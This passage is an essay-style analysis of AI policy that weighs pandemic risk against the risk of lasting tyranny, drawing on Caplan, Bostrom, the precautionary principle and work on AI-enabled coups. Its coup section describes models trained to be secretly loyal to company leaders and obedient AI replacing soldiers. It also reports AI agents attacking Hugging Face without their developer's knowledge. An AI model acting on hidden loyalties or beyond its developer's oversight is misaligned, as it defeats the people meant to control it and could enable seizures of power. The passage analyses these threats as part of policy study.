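He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1 percent if the number does not fall at all. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork. But if they are right, and if such a tyranny is as bad as extinction, creating a world government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction over the same period by at least about 20 percentage points.

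Caplan accepted that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". But he thought history showed that people underrate moderation and inaction. He gave the example of poverty in the twentieth century, when countries that "did nothing" about it often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is weak evidence about extinction, because a country can recover from a slow response to poverty, and because nobody would be left to study a case in which inaction had killed everyone.

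In a 2008 Econlib blog post, Caplan said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. His 5 percent estimate is still high compared with the asteroid risk. Spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about 0.5 percent per century, or 25 times the chance of a major impact.

He would let individuals use new technologies freely and watch governments closely. He estimated that cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the risk of lasting totalitarianism to 3 percent if parents were free to decide how to use it, and raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively. His advice is much riskier for a technology that would let one person kill millions of strangers, which parents can't do by choosing their children's genes.

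### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear bombs could have been a black ball. They require uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would not have kept the secret for long, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Even if the only people who used the bombs were curious to see what would happen, they would have destroyed many cities.

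Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless governments gain much greater powers. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

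If a single person could cause a catastrophe, persuading most people not to cause one would achieve little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A general defence would require governments to catch nearly everyone who tried. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials can send the police. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of the world's GDP. A global authority would also have to deal with countries that refused to take part.

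Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots suppress rebellions, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He and Caplan disagree less than their titles suggest, because Caplan would accept some risk of tyranny to prevent certain doom, and Bostrom agrees that preventing doom this way could lead to tyranny.

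They differ more over whether governments can safely wait. Bostrom argues that somebody might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of its publication, while a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. He considers building one in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a bad government could switch it on. He also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from rushing to build a worse one in a crisis. That is possible, but any government that wanted such a system could make the same claim.

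Surveillance may not be the only defence. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also be enough against a biological black ball. The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer is less hopeful in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He thinks defenders may not foresee every threat and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He reluctantly considers that everyone, including government officials, may need constant monitoring, and asks readers for a better idea.

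For AI, this makes defences against an engineered pandemic especially important. If DNA screening, masks and fast vaccines can make the danger tolerable, a government doesn't have to choose between the catastrophe Caplan fears and the one Bostrom fears, but otherwise it may have to.

### Why "better safe than sorry" doesn't help

Under the precautionary principle, governments should guard against serious dangers before scientists are certain about them. Its weak versions only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, which few people would dispute. A strong version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, applies whenever an activity has a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe.

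The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that the most extreme version of the precautionary principle, which demands action if a catastrophe is merely possible, defeats itself. Greenhouse gases might cause a catastrophe, so the principle requires banning them at once. But a sudden ban might cause an economic collapse that leads to a nuclear war, so the principle also forbids the ban. AI raises the same problem. A model might help terrorists start a pandemic, but a government that took control of all models to stop them might become a permanent tyranny.

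One could instead choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If so, this rule would reject a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent tyranny even if the alternative was a 50 percent chance of extinction.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel considers several ways to save the principle from this contradiction. Governments could require some minimum of evidence before applying it, but the contradiction returns if the evidence that the precaution is dangerous also meets that minimum. Another philosopher, Per Sandin, suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, surgeons who give patients antibiotics to prevent infections could ignore the chance of breeding resistant bacteria.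 Steel sees no good reason to ignore it, and the same objection applies to judging a licence only by how well it prevents pandemics.

Steel's solution includes a consistency test. The version of the precautionary principle that a government uses to justify a precaution must not also rule out that precaution. To apply this test to AI, we need to know how controlling AI could lead to tyranny.

### How a small group could seize power

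In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. According to sources that Bostrom cites, at one point they held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Their coup still collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse to obey.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A company's leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the army might then buy it without knowing about that loyalty. A small group could also have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, designing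 weapons and planning a coup.

This would also help a tyranny last. The regimes Caplan describes softened because their officials lost faith in them, and a government that ran on obedient machines would have fewer officials who could lose faith.

These are forecasts, and they assume AI systems more capable and reliable than today's. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents worked together on an attack without their developer's knowledge, but someone planning a coup would need agents that stayed under control.

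Writers also disagree about how long one group could stay ahead. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc dominate the world. Caplan replied in his chapter that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly for long enough to do that. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, which supports his reply. His reply would be less convincing if AI began to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then be enough.

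*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats lasting totalitarianism as a serious global problem and cites Caplan. The organisation's later profile on extreme power concentration also considers slower routes than a coup, such as an economy in which the people at the top no longer need most other people's work.

### Do licensing and a state project pass Steel's test?

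A narrow licence might apply to several companies, let courts overturn an official's decision, and expire unless the legislature renews it. A single state project would put the most capable models under one government's control, perhaps in secret, an arrangement whose other costs came up earlier. Whether the precautionary principle accepts each policy depends on how much evidence of a catastrophe it requires:

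| Evidence required | Unrestricted AI development | Narrow licence | Single state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mere possibility | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A plausible mechanism | Reject | Probably accept | Reject |
| A past catastrophe caused by AI | Accept | Accept | Accept |

In the first row, the principle rules out everything, as Manson warned. In the last row, it rules out nothing, so it gives no reason to adopt either remedy.

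Unrestricted AI could plausibly cause a pandemic, which is a reason to adopt some precaution. A narrow licence could end in permanent tyranny only if the courts, the legislature and the competing companies all failed. That could happen, but it would take many steps, and a country would have several chances to change course.

A state project could lead to tyranny in far fewer steps, because the head of government might already command the army and would gain sole use of the best AI. Someone who supports the project because uncontrolled AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe also has to count the risk of tyranny as a reason against it.

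Whether licensing passes the test depends on its design. A scheme that left one company in the market, with secret rules and no appeal, would be much closer to a state project and could fail too. A good scheme could even make a coup less likely, for example by requiring outside experts to check each model for secret loyalties.

A remedy that fails the test could still be the best choice if every other option fails too. A government with no other defence against a likely pandemic would have to weigh how probable and how bad each catastrophe was, and the precautionary principle provides no method for comparing them.

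### Sharing control without sharing the technology

Giving many people access to equally powerful AI is the obvious way to prevent a coup, but it would replace one catastrophic risk with another if the AI could design a pandemic virus. Some concentration of control may be necessary to stop very dangerous technology from spreading. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine.

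People can share control of a technology without each having a copy. Bostrom proposes surveillance systems that work only if several independent parties agree, and a government could require the same for a dangerous AI model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want more than one group to oversee the most capable systems.

Suppose each person who might control such a model has a 20 percent chance of being willing to abuse it. If five people hold keys and any three can unlock it, the chance that at least three are willing to abuse it is about 6 percent. If all five must agree, the chance falls to 0.03 percent. But if each keyholder also has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, all five would be available only 59 percent of the time, while at least three would be available 99 percent of the time.

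These figures hold only if the keyholders are independent. Five officials who owe their jobs to the same president might all do what he wants, and then the extra keys would add almost no protection. Keys held by a court, an opposition party or an allied country would protect more, but a government in a hurry would be less willing to grant them.

### A longer list

The risk of tyranny is a better reason to reject a remedy than lost competition or extra paperwork, because tyranny might be permanent. A government can reasonably respond to that risk by choosing a weaker defence against pandemics or spending more on preventing coups, but the risk of tyranny doesn't make a pandemic any less likely.

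Sagan and Ostro wrote that asteroids pose two kinds of danger, one natural and one man-made. Discovering the second did not change their estimate of the first. When a commenter told Huemer that the state is an existential risk, he agreed but replied that this didn't show how to deal with dangerous individuals.
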